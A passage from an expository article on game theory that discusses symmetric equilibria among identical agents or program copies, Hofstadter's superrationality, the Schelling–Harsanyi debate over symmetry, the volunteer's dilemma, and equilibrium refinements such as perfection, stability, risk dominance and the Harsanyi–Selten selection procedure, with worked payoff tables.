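Sometimes the players cannot avoid using the same strategy. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars that run the same software. Another example is what game theorists call absentmindedness, where an agent faces the same decision twice and can't remember the first time. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) describes a thought experiment by Richard Shiffrin and colleagues in which one person plays both sides of a game and, between the two decisions, takes a drug that erases short-term memory.

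One argument for requiring symmetric play is that players with identical decision procedures and identical information must have the same probability of taking any given action. This argument does not depend on any claim about what is rational or fair. One objection is that copies of a program rarely have identical information. For example, two cars running the same program may approach a junction from different sides, and the program can use that difference. This is true, but each copy still follows the same rule for turning what it senses into an action. If the designer knows that the copies will receive different inputs, the analyst should include those inputs in the game's description.

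Copies must also be able to randomise independently. If two copies use the same random numbers, they always make the same choice. In the allocation game, they would get 0 every time, whatever probability the designer gave to High.

The argument shows that the copies' strategy will be symmetric, but which symmetric strategy is best depends on who receives the payoffs. Suppose one company owns both copies in the allocation game and wants the highest total. If each copy chooses High with probability q, they take different roles with probability 2q(1 − q) and earn 3 in total when they do. The company's expected total is therefore 6q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 1.5 at q = 1/2. Each copy then earns 3/4 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

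Now suppose that two owners have each bought a copy, and each keeps only their own copy's payoff. With q = 1/2, an owner who reprograms their copy to choose High every time raises that copy's expected payoff from 3/4 to 1. If the owners can change their copies separately, q = 2/3 is the only setting that neither has a reason to change.

| Who receives the payoffs | Best or stable probability of High | Expected payoff per copy |
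|---|---|---|
| One owner receives both | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Two owners receive one each | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The single owner's solution is also an equilibrium of a different game, in which both copies try to maximize the total payoff. High then gives an expected total of 3(1 − q) and Low gives 3q, which are equal at q = 1/2. The same calculation applies to Shiffrin's forgetful player if that player keeps the payoffs from both sides. Tewolde and colleagues see no sharp distinction between absentminded agents, copies of one agent, and symmetric agents who play symmetry-respecting strategies. That seems right for team games, but when the players' interests differ, we also need to know whose payoff each player is trying to raise.

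### Cooperation between identical reasoners

The case for symmetric equilibria is easy to confuse with a more radical claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. This equilibrium is already symmetric, so requiring symmetry doesn't change it. But if one designer writes a single program for both players and wants the highest total payoff, the program should cooperate, because the total is then 4 instead of 2.

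In a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, Douglas Hofstadter argued that two separate people should also cooperate if both are perfectly rational and know it. He called such players superrational. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, quotes the main premise: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." Both players will therefore make the same choice, and since mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection, they should cooperate.

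The first part of this argument resembles the uniqueness argument, because a single rational answer must be the same for interchangeable players. The two arguments differ in how they evaluate a change of strategy. Here u(x, y) denotes the payoff to a player who uses strategy x against an opponent who uses y.

- In a symmetric equilibrium, u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every strategy y. The player considers changing strategy while the opponent's stays the same.
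- In a superrational solution, u(x, x) ≥ u(y, y) for every strategy y. The player considers both strategies changing together.

Fourny defines the superrational solution for pure strategies. In the allocation game, this gives no guidance, because both players get 0 whether they both choose High or both choose Low. If we allow mixed strategies, the solution is the best symmetric profile, in which each player chooses High half the time. The table compares the two solutions in four games, treating yellow, blue and green as indistinguishable in the colour game.

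| Game | Best symmetric equilibrium | Payoff to each | Best symmetric profile | Payoff to each | Most that one player could get by deviating from the best profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | 1 | Both cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken | Each swerves with probability 0.9 | −0.1 | Both swerve | 0 | 1 |
| Allocation game | Each chooses High with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | Each chooses High with probability 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
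| Colour game | Both name red | 10 | Both name red | 10 | 10 |

In the first three games, the best symmetric profile gives a higher payoff than the symmetric equilibrium, but a player could gain by deviating from that profile. In the colour game, the two are the same, and Emmons and colleagues' theorem shows that this is true of team games generally. Accepting or rejecting Hofstadter's reasoning therefore does not change the solution of a team game, but the disagreement matters when one player can gain at another's expense.

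The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the superrational argument the fallacy of the twins. Even if two rational players are certain to make the same choice, it doesn't follow that one can change the other's choice by changing their own. A player who asks what would happen if they defected is imagining doing something other than what they will do, and nothing in the description of the game implies that the opponent would also defect. If the opponent cooperates, defecting gives 3 instead of 2.

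Fourny answers that superrational players reject the assumption that the opponent's choice would stay the same. They regard the choices as linked because both result from the same reasoning, not because one causes the other. On this view, if the reasoning had led one player to defect, it would have led the other to defect too. The dispute is thus about which facts a player should hold fixed when considering a different action, and the payoffs don't determine which ones.

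The link between players' choices is much more reliable for copies of a program than for people, because a designer who changes the program changes what every copy does. Two people might accept every step of Hofstadter's argument except the last, or doubt that the other has understood it. Hofstadter tried a 20-player version of the game on a group of colleagues, and Fourny reports that the mathematics writer Martin Gardner eventually chose to defect, with some regret. Anyone who had cooperated because they believed all thoughtful players would do the same would have been wrong about Gardner.

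Superrationality in this form applies only to symmetric games. To extend it to other games, one can replace each group of interchangeable players with a single player, who chooses one strategy for the whole group and receives the group's average payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves one player, who chooses between a payoff of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A game with two interchangeable buyers and one seller becomes a two-player game, which may again have several equilibria.

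The result of this reduction depends heavily on which strategies are available. Suppose we change the allocation game so that both players get 0.1 if they both choose High. If the single player can use only High or Low, High is better because it gives 0.1 and Low gives 0, so the two original players both choose High every time. If the single player can also tell both of them to toss independent fair coins, the expected payoff rises to 0.775.

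Fourny's work on perfect prediction extends superrationality without using symmetry. It covers games in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. The method discards every outcome that gives some player less than that player could guarantee, then repeats this with the remaining outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so the first round discards the two outcomes in which one player gets 0. Only matching choices remain, so a player can now guarantee 2 by cooperating. The second round therefore discards mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation. In some games no outcome survives, but if one does, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.

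## Arguments against requiring symmetric play

Thomas Schelling, who introduced focal points, also wrote the best-known argument against symmetry as a principle of rational play. He was criticizing bargaining theory, where Nash and Harsanyi had made symmetry an axiom, but much of his argument also applies to the allocation game.

### Symmetry as an axiom of bargaining

In a bargaining problem, two people can share a gain if they agree on how to share it, and otherwise each gets a fixed disagreement payoff. Nash's symmetry axiom, from 1950, applies when the two positions are interchangeable, meaning that the disagreement payoffs are equal and that whenever the players can reach the utilities (x, y), they can also reach (y, x). The axiom requires the solution to give both players the same utility. Nash's three other axioms require that the solution leave no gains unclaimed, not depend on the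 units of either player's utility, and stay the same if the players lose only alternatives they would not have chosen. The only solution that meets all four maximises the product of the players' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If two people can divide $100, get nothing if they disagree, and value money in proportion to its amount, the product is x(100 − x), which is largest when each gets $50.

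Harsanyi defended the axiom by arguing that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than the bargainer would concede in the same position. Schelling replied in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper, and included a later version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

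Suppose that A and B readily agree to give A $80 and B $20. B expected A to demand $80, A expected B to accept $20, and each knew what the other expected. Schelling finds no error in these expectations, which were all correct. An observer who would have expected an equal split can call A and B irrational only by making symmetry part of the definition of rationality, which "begs the question".

A defender of the axiom can ask how A and B came to share this expectation. To the nearest cent, there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 that give both people something, and two people picking at random would almost never agree. Schelling accepts that they need a clue, such as "A $80, B $20" written on a blackboard, or a report that another pair split their money that way. Equal division is also a clue, and often a strong one, because only one division is equal. On this view, symmetry is one focal point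 among several, and how strongly it attracts people is an empirical question.

Symmetry alone does not single out equal division. Suppose two players divide $100 by writing down their demands in secret, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $100. Both demanding $50 is a symmetric equilibrium, but so is each demanding $20 with probability 1/4 and $80 with probability 3/4. A demand of $20 always succeeds and a demand of $80 succeeds a quarter of the time, so each has an expected payoff of $20. Nash's axiom that no gains go unclaimed excludes this second equilibrium, but his symmetry axiom does not.

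Symmetry is even less useful as a clue in the allocation game. Two people dividing money can converge on $50 each, but the only pure outcomes that treat the players of the allocation game alike are the two collisions. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed a similar game in their 1957 textbook and argued that any reason one player gives for a favourable equilibrium has a mirror image for the other player, so "it seems inevitable that we both lose". Schelling answers that any helpful clue in such a game must favour one player. A rational player should therefore be willing to take the smaller share when the clue points that way.

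How confident a player must be in a clue before following it depends on the payoffs. Suppose a clue suggests High for Player 1 and Low for Player 2, and each player thinks the other will follow it with probability r. Player 2 gets r on average from Low and 2(1 − r) from High, so should follow the clue only if r is at least 2/3. Player 1 gets 2r from High and 1 − r from Low, so should follow it only if r is at least 1/3. The player whom the clue disfavours thus needs more confidence in it, and may not have it. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that labels often fail to coordinate players who disagree about which outcome is better.

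### Symmetrical procedures

Schelling also objected to assuming that bargainers have the same moves available and use them in the same way. Suppose talks end at midnight and changing an offer takes a little time. At some last moment, both players must then settle their final offers without seeing each other's. Either player can force this silent game by refusing to agree earlier. If the silent game has a predictable and efficient outcome, neither player can expect to gain from the earlier talks.

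Schelling compares symmetric bargaining to a race among people who all run equally fast and know it. Every race ends in a tie, so nobody has a reason to run. Real bargaining is interesting because people can take steps such as committing themselves or cutting off communication. For example, suppose two players are dividing money in a room with a turnstile that lets players leave but not return, and an offer stays on record after the player who made it has gone. The first player to leave can demand most of the money, and the other must accept or get nothing.

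If a coin toss decided who starts closer to the turnstile, the players would have equal prospects before the toss, but one would still end up with most of the money. An analyst who described the game only by its equal average payoffs would miss how people play it. Schelling instead leaves open whether the players' moves and results will be symmetrical. He allows symmetric solutions as long as the analyst has a reason to think that neither player can get ahead of the other.

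### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered Schelling's criticism in *On the rationality postulates underlying the theory of cooperative games* (1961). According to *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009), he wanted to add a postulate of strong rationality, under which rational behaviour in a game depends only on the payoffs. The sign on the blackboard doesn't change the payoffs, so A and B may not use it. In a footnote responding to Schelling, Harsanyi promised to extend the theory to noncooperative games. *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games* (Harsanyi, 1962) proposed a small set of postulates meant to give a determinate solution in all known classes of games. This project eventually led to his 1988 book with Selten.

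The postulate is most plausible in what Hillas and Kohlberg call a Tabula-Rasa game, where the players know nothing beyond the rules. Hillas and Kohlberg also report Harsanyi's related argument that players with the same information should form the same assessment of how everyone will choose. But players can share an assessment that isn't symmetrical, as Schelling's A and B do when both expect A to get $80. To rule out their agreement, Harsanyi needs the stronger claim that they should ignore the sign, a claim Schelling disputes.

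According to Myerson, Schelling's response was that any theorist's selection rule would be self-enforcing once everyone accepted it. If all players of the allocation game accept that they should treat each other alike, nobody gains by deviating from the mixed equilibrium. If they can see each other's ages and all accept that the older player takes High, nobody gains by breaking that rule either, and both players earn more than in the mixed equilibrium. Myerson adds that people might see the theorist as claiming political authority over them, because coordinating expectations is one of a leader's basic functions.

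Schelling partly agreed with Harsanyi. He conceded that in a game with no details except its numbers, the players might have only mathematical symmetry to work with. Harsanyi's symmetry postulate models every game this way, which is reasonable for strangers who share no cue but works poorly for two people looking at the same sign. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (Innocenti 2008) traces the history of the debate, and an earlier version concludes that later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's ideas. Convenience may have played a part, since the postulate lets theorists stay within mathematics, as Schelling had noted.

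### The cost of symmetric play

Even if rationality permits symmetric play, it can be expensive. In the allocation game, it pays less than even the lesser role in a pure equilibrium, and this does not depend on the particular numbers. If the good role is worth h and the lesser role is worth l, players in the mixed equilibrium choose High with probability h/(h + l), and each earns

l × h/(h + l)

which is always less than l.

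Symmetric play can also waste everything the players could gain. Myerson models property with a game in which two people each decide whether to claim an asset worth V. A lone claimant gets V, a person who defers gets 0, and two rival claimants each lose c in a fight. In a pure equilibrium, one person claims and the other defers, so one of them owns the asset. In the symmetric equilibrium, each claims with probability V/(V + c) and has an expected payoff of 0. With V = 99 and c = 1, they fight about 98% of the time, and the expected cost of fighting cancels out the expected gain from the rare cases when only one person claims. Myerson interprets this equilibrium as a society with ill-defined property rights.

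Players can avoid this waste only if they can tell themselves apart, for example with the help of a shared signal or the history of their earlier meetings. Without such help, aiming for an asymmetric equilibrium may be far worse than playing symmetrically. Tewolde and colleagues make this point with Chicken, where drivers who each aim for their favourite equilibrium both get −10. To find the symmetric equilibrium, suppose the other driver swerves with probability s. The expected payoffs are then:

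- −(1 − s) from swerving
- s − 10(1 − s) from going straight

These are equal at s = 0.9, where both are −0.1. (Tewolde and colleagues print 0.1, but their payoffs give a negative number.)

| Game | Symmetric equilibrium | Worse role in a pure equilibrium | Both players pursue their favourite equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation game | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ownership game, V = 99 and c = 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
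| Chicken | −0.1 | −1 | −10 |

The objection that symmetric play gives low payoffs is strongest in the allocation game, where both players do worse by playing symmetrically. In Chicken, the driver who has to swerve in a pure equilibrium gets −1 and would prefer the symmetric equilibrium. Players also need a more reliable clue in Chicken, because a driver whose clue is to go straight should do so only if the other will swerve with probability at least 0.9.

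### A player's incentive to mix

Players in a mixed equilibrium gain nothing by randomising. Van Damme notes that they would therefore randomise only to keep the other players in equilibrium, and asks why anyone would want to do that. He cites a 1972 paper by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler on this difficulty.

The problem is worse in the allocation game, because a player can get the equilibrium payoff without relying on the opponent.

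- If the opponent chooses High, the player gets 1 by choosing Low, so the expected payoff is 1 − p.
- If the opponent chooses Low, the player gets 2 by choosing High, so the expected payoff is 2p.

The smaller of these numbers is largest when 1 − p = 2p, which gives p = 1/3. A player who chooses High with probability 1/3 gets 2/3 on average whatever the opponent does. Choosing High with probability 2/3, as in the equilibrium strategy, does not guarantee that average.

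| Player's strategy | Opponent always chooses High | Opponent always chooses Low | Opponent chooses High with probability 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High with probability 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| High with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always High | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Always Low | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

A maximin strategy maximises the payoff a player can guarantee. Harsanyi at one stage recommended maximin strategies in games like this one, where the equilibrium gives each player no more than they can guarantee themselves.

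But the maximin strategies, in which each player chooses High with probability 1/3, are not an equilibrium. Against an opponent who plays this way, a player can raise their expected payoff from 2/3 to 4/3 by always choosing High. If both players reason this way, both choose High and get nothing. The objection counts against using the mixed equilibrium as advice, but it doesn't support asymmetric play, because two players who both use the maximin strategy are still behaving symmetrically.

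This difficulty is more serious in some games than in others. In the ownership game, a person who defers is sure to get 0, which is also the symmetric equilibrium payoff, while a person who mixes as the equilibrium requires loses 0.99 on average if the rival always claims. In Chicken, the most a driver can guarantee is −1, by always swerving, so the equilibrium payoff of −0.1 is an improvement. The difficulty disappears when the symmetric equilibrium is pure and strict, as when both players name red in the colour game.

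Harsanyi's idea of tiny private payoffs gives players some incentive to act as the mixed equilibrium describes. Suppose that choosing High gives each player an extra εt, where ε is small and t is a number between 0 and 1 that only that player knows, with all values equally likely. If the opponent chooses High with probability q, a player prefers High when 2(1 − q) + εt is more than q, which means that t must exceed (3q − 2)/ε. In a symmetric equilibrium, the probability of this must itself be q:

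1 − (3q − 2)/ε = q, so q = (2 + ε)/(3 + ε)

With ε = 0.1, q is about 0.677, and it approaches 2/3 as ε shrinks. Nearly every player now strictly prefers one action, but by less than ε, so a slight doubt about the opponent's behaviour could reverse the preference. Small departures from the mixture can also grow if Player 1 and Player 2 always come from two separate populations whose members imitate successful members, but these departures shrink if both players come from the same population.

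### Consistency between games

Another objection compares a rule's verdicts in different games. Suppose some players are certain to follow a solution. The others then face a smaller game among themselves, and it seems natural that the solution of the smaller game should give them the same strategies as before. Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, show that no rule for selecting among equilibria can meet this requirement along with two others. A rule here assigns a set of strategy profiles to every game. The axioms, which van Damme also describes, are as follows:

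- One-person rationality: in a game with a single player, the rule selects the strategies that maximise that player's payoff.
- Consistency: if the rule selects a profile and we fix some players' strategies as in that profile, then in the reduced game the rule selects the remaining players' part of the profile.
- Non-emptiness: the rule selects at least one profile in every game.

In finite games with mixed strategies, the only rule that satisfies all three conditions selects every Nash equilibrium. *The Consistency Principle for Games in Strategic Form* (Peleg and Tijs, 1992) had earlier characterised Nash equilibrium by one-person rationality, consistency and converse consistency. Converse consistency means that a profile that is a solution of every reduced game is also a solution of the whole game. The later theorem is a problem for selection because it does not require this condition.

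One half of the proof shows that the rule can select only Nash equilibria. Take any profile it selects and fix every player's strategy except one. Consistency requires the rule to select the remaining player's strategy in the one-person game that is left, and one-person rationality requires that strategy to be a best response. This holds for every player, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The other half shows that the rule cannot leave any equilibrium out. It does this by embedding the game in a larger one that has only one equilibrium. A small example starts with the equilibrium of the allocation game in which Player 1 chooses High and Player 2 chooses Low, and adds a third player, who chooses Leave or Intervene.

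- If Player 3 chooses Leave, the other two get their usual payoffs from the allocation game.
- If Player 3 chooses Intervene, Player 1 gets 1 for High and 0 for Low, and Player 2 gets 1 for Low and 0 for High, whatever the other does.
- Player 3 gets 1 for choosing Leave when Player 2 chooses Low, or Intervene when Player 2 chooses High, and 0 otherwise.

The only equilibrium of this game is for Player 1 to choose High, Player 2 Low and Player 3 Leave. If Player 3 always intervened, Player 2 would choose Low, and Player 3 would do better to choose Leave. So Player 3 must sometimes choose Leave, which is worthwhile only if Player 2 chooses Low at least half the time. High is then better for Player 1 whether or not Player 3 intervenes. When Player 1 chooses High, Low is better for Player 2 either way, so Player 3 always chooses Leave.

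Non-emptiness requires the rule to select this equilibrium. When Player 3's choice is fixed at Leave, Players 1 and 2 face the ordinary allocation game, and consistency requires the rule to select High for Player 1 and Low for Player 2. A rule that requires symmetry selects only the mixed equilibrium in that game, so it violates consistency.

The theorem also applies to rules unrelated to symmetry, such as choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoffs or the least risk. Anyone who wants to select among equilibria in all finite games has to give up one of the axioms, and consistency is the natural candidate. In the three-player game, everybody knows that an intervention would push Player 1 towards High and Player 2 towards Low. This knowledge distinguishes the two players even though no intervention takes place. Two strangers in the ordinary allocation game have no such knowledge to distinguish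 them, so an analyst who takes account of frames can give the two situations different solutions.

Harsanyi could not give this reply, because the payoffs in the two situations are identical and, under the strong rationality postulate, only payoffs matter. The theorem is therefore a greater problem for those who derive symmetry from payoffs alone than for those who derive it from what the players can distinguish. *The consistency principle for set-valued solutions* (Dufwenberg, Norde and colleagues, 2001) instead studies consistency for solutions that consist of sets.

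### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose N people each gain V if at least one of them does a task, such as calling for help, and each person who does it loses C, which is less than V. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets 0. There are N pure equilibria, each with a different lone volunteer, and one symmetric equilibrium.

To find the symmetric equilibrium, let p be the probability that each person volunteers. A volunteer gets V − C for certain. Anyone else gets V unless all the other N − 1 people also hold back, so their expected payoff is V[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹]. Setting the two equal gives

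(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ = C/V

p = 1 − (C/V)^(1/(N − 1))

The probability that nobody volunteers is (1 − p)ᴺ, which equals (C/V)^(N/(N − 1)). As N grows, the exponent falls towards 1, and since C/V is less than 1, the probability rises towards C/V. The table uses V = 4 and C = 1.

| Group size | Probability that a given person volunteers | Probability that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
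| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

Under symmetric play, adding people who could help makes it less likely that anyone will. Each person's expected payoff stays at V − C = 3, however large the group. In a pure equilibrium, the lone volunteer also gets 3 and everyone else gets 4, so nobody is better off under symmetric play. The objection about guarantees also applies, since anyone can guarantee 3 by volunteering.

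Symmetry causes only part of this loss. If a designer set one common probability of volunteering for a group of ten to maximize their total payoff, the best choice would be about 34%. The group would then lack a volunteer less than 2% of the time, and the average payoff would be about 3.6, compared with 3 in the symmetric equilibrium and 3.9 in a pure one. Two-thirds of the gap between the two equilibria therefore arises because people in equilibrium ignore how their volunteering benefits others, and the other third arises because they must all use the same strategy. In the allocation game, the average payoff is 2/3 in the symmetric equilibrium, 3/4 with the best common probability and 3/2 in a pure equilibrium, so symmetry accounts for nine-tenths of the gap.

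Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested the symmetric equilibrium's predictions in the laboratory in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (2017). People in larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell in larger groups, although the equilibrium predicts that it should rise. They explain this with a model in which people's choices are somewhat noisy.

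A little noise can reverse the prediction. Suppose everyone volunteers at least 5% of the time, whether from kindness or by mistake. With V = 4 and C = 1, this is more than the equilibrium probability in any group larger than 28, so nobody in such a group has a reason to volunteer more often. The chance of no volunteer is then 0.95ᴺ, which falls from 23% for a group of 29 to 0.6% for a group of 100. The experiment is evidence against the exact probabilities of the symmetric equilibrium, but it does not favour the pure equilibria, in which every group would have exactly one volunteer.

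## How to choose among several symmetry-respecting equilibria

Requiring symmetry leaves one equilibrium in the allocation game, because only the mixed equilibrium stays the same when the players swap roles. Other games have several symmetric equilibria, so choosing among them requires a further criterion. The colour game has three equilibria that treat yellow, blue and green alike, and they give each player 10, 4 and about 2.86. Manning and Horton (2026) studied a large family of two-player games in *General Social Agents* and found one game with 10,051 symmetric equilibria.

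### Perfect and proper equilibrium

Selten introduced perfect equilibrium in 1975 to test whether an equilibrium can survive small mistakes. The test uses restricted versions of the game in which every player must take every action with at least some tiny probability. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if equilibria of the restricted games approach it for at least one way of shrinking these minimum probabilities to zero.

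Requiring trembling-hand perfection can eliminate a symmetric equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the opponent will choose A by mistake, A is the better choice, so this equilibrium isn't trembling-hand perfect.

Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, adds the requirement that players make serious mistakes far less often than minor ones. If one action has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability can be at most ε times the other's, where ε shrinks to zero. This requirement matters if the game also has a harmful third action, C. Both players receive the payoff shown in the table.

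| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Player 1 chooses C | −3 | −1 | −1 |

The equilibrium in which both players choose B is now perfect, because if the opponent strays to A and C equally often, the risk of playing A against C outweighs the chance of matching on A. But against an opponent who chooses B, switching from B to C lowers a player's payoff by 1, while switching to A leaves it unchanged. Properness therefore requires C to be a much rarer mistake than A. This makes A a better choice than B, so the equilibrium is not proper.

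Neither test rules out any equilibrium of the allocation game. The two pure equilibria pass because they are strict, and the mixed one passes because it already gives every action positive probability. All three candidates in the colour game also pass. The even mixture of yellow, blue and green passes because, when a partner names red only by mistake, naming red yields almost nothing, while naming any of the other colours yields about 4.

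### Strategic stability

In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed a stricter test, strategic stability, which applies to sets of equilibria. A set is stable if, for every pattern of sufficiently small mistakes, the restricted game has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller set within it has this property. Perfection requires only one such pattern. Each of the three equilibria of the allocation game still passes as a set of one.

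Stability can help choose an equilibrium when a player has turned down another option. Suppose Player 1 can either take 1.5 for certain or play the allocation game with Player 2. Playing and then choosing Low gives Player 1 at most 1, so it is worse than taking the 1.5. If Player 1 plays, Player 2 should therefore expect High and choose Low. Player 1 can foresee this and will play, because High then gives Player 1 a payoff of 2. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. If Player 2 had the outside option instead, the same reasoning would give Player 2 the better role.

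Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives a different answer, as van Damme shows with a similar game. The payoffs are symmetric once the players reach the allocation game, so the theory requires the mixed equilibrium there, which is worth 2/3. Player 1 should therefore take the 1.5, and if Player 1 plays anyway, Player 2 has to treat that as a mistake. Van Damme considers each position coherent but the two incompatible. If frames can break symmetries, there is a reason to prefer forward induction here, because both players saw Player 1 decline the offer, and that distinguishes the players as well as a number on a screen would.

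### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. This criterion is easy to apply, but it ignores what happens if the players fail to coordinate. The standard example is the stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
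| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two symmetric strict equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. Each player gets 4 when both hunt stag and an expected payoff of 3 in the other two equilibria, so the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates both.

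Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance compares what the players would lose by deviating. Write dᵢ(s) for player i's loss from being the only one to deviate from equilibrium s. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, s risk-dominates s′ if

d₁(s) × d₂(s) > d₁(s′) × d₂(s′)

A player who abandons joint stag gets 3 instead of 4, so the product of the two players' losses is 1 × 1 = 1. A player who abandons joint hare gets 0 instead of 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9. Joint hare therefore risk-dominates joint stag. Hunting stag is worthwhile only if a player is at least 75% confident that the other will do the same.

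Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use a bet to challenge the common view that rational players should obviously hunt stag. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. The best equilibrium is for both to accept, but accepting is worthwhile only if you are at least 90% sure that the other person will too. They believe that many people would hesitate even after talking to the other person, and they cite experiments in which people often fail to reach the best equilibrium.

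Payoff dominance also depends on payoffs that have no effect on anyone's incentives. Suppose a sponsor pays each hunter 2 whenever the other hunts hare. Joint hare is now worth 5 and a lone stag hunter gets 2. Neither hunter can influence their own bonus, so their best responses don't change, and the products are still 1 and 9. But joint hare now payoff-dominates joint stag. Risk dominance avoids this problem because Harsanyi and Selten derive it from axioms that include the condition that only best responses matter. Under another of their axioms, if a game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. The allocation game is an example, since both products are 2 × 1 = 2.

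Talking may not help the hunters either. Robert Aumann pointed this out for stag hunts in which a hare hunter does better if the other player hunts stag. In van Damme's version, for example, a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if the other hunts hare. Each player then wants the other to hunt stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, so a promise to hunt stag carries no information. The objection is weaker for the table above, where a hare hunter gets 3 either way and so gains nothing by lying.

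Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first in their 1988 theory but conceded that their arguments for this were not compelling. In 1995 Harsanyi dropped payoff comparisons and proposed comparing all the equilibria at once to choose the least risky one.

### Harsanyi and Selten's procedure

Because payoff and risk dominance can leave a tie, the 1988 theory makes them part of a longer procedure. In outline, and leaving out many details that van Damme describes, the procedure has five steps:

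1. Give every action the same small chance of occurring by mistake. Solve this perturbed game, and then let the chance shrink to zero.
2. Split the game into parts that can be solved separately, remove inferior actions and merge equivalent ones.
3. Find the smallest sets of actions that contain all the best responses to themselves, and take one equilibrium from each as a candidate.
4. Discard candidates that others dominate, giving payoff dominance priority over risk dominance.
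5. If several candidates remain, replace them with the equilibrium that the tracing procedure reaches from their average, and compare it with the candidates discarded last.

The tracing procedure is a model of how players with a rough initial guess arrive at an equilibrium. The guess, or prior, assigns a mixed strategy to each player. For each number t between 0 and 1, the procedure defines a game in which a player's payoff is

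t × (payoff against the others' actual strategies) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the prior)

At t = 0, each player chooses a best response to the prior. At t = 1, they play the original game. The procedure finds the equilibrium at t = 0 and follows it as t increases.

Harsanyi and Selten also use tracing to define risk dominance in larger games. In the stag hunt, a player who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability z should hunt stag if z is above 3/4. An observer who considers every value of z equally likely therefore expects each player to hunt stag with probability 1/4, and this is the prior. Against this prior, hunting stag yields 1 on average and hunting hare yields 3, so both players start with hare. They have no reason to change as t rises, so joint hare risk-dominates joint stag, as the product formula also implies.

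The allocation game is harder because neither of the two candidates, the pure equilibria, dominates the other in payoff or in risk. In the average of the two, each player chooses High half the time, and this average becomes the prior.

- At t = 0, High pays 1 and Low pays 1/2, so both players choose High.
- As t rises, they take more account of the collision. High now pays 1 − t, and Low pays t + (1 − t)/2. High remains better until t = 1/3.
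- At t = 1/3, both players become willing to switch at the same moment. One path leads to the equilibrium where only Player 1 has switched, another to the one where only Player 2 has, and on a third both players begin to mix.
- On the third path, each player chooses High with probability 1/2 + 1/(6t), which falls from 1 at t = 1/3 to 2/3 at t = 1.

The basic procedure cannot choose among these paths. Harsanyi and Selten therefore add a small logarithmic term to the payoffs, which discourages players from giving any action a probability close to zero, and then let this term vanish. With this term, only one path leads away from the starting point. Exchanging the players gives a path from the same starting point, which must be the same path, so both players use the same strategy all along it, and it ends at the mixed equilibrium.

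The uniform mistakes in step 1 can have odd effects. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, studies games that players can solve by repeatedly deleting dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. He shows that Harsanyi and Selten's solution can differ from the equilibrium that survives this deletion. The symmetric game below shares this feature with his examples. The table gives a player's own payoff.

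| | Opponent chooses X | Opponent chooses Y | Opponent chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 1 |

X is always the worst choice, so we can delete it. Z then does as well as Y against Y and better against Z, so we can delete Y too. Both players choose Z and get 1. But if opponents choose X and Z by mistake equally often, Y earns 2 more than Z against X and only 1 less against Z. These mistaken choices of X make both choosing Y a strict equilibrium of the perturbed game. It gives each player about 2, so it payoff-dominates both choosing Z, and the procedure selects it.

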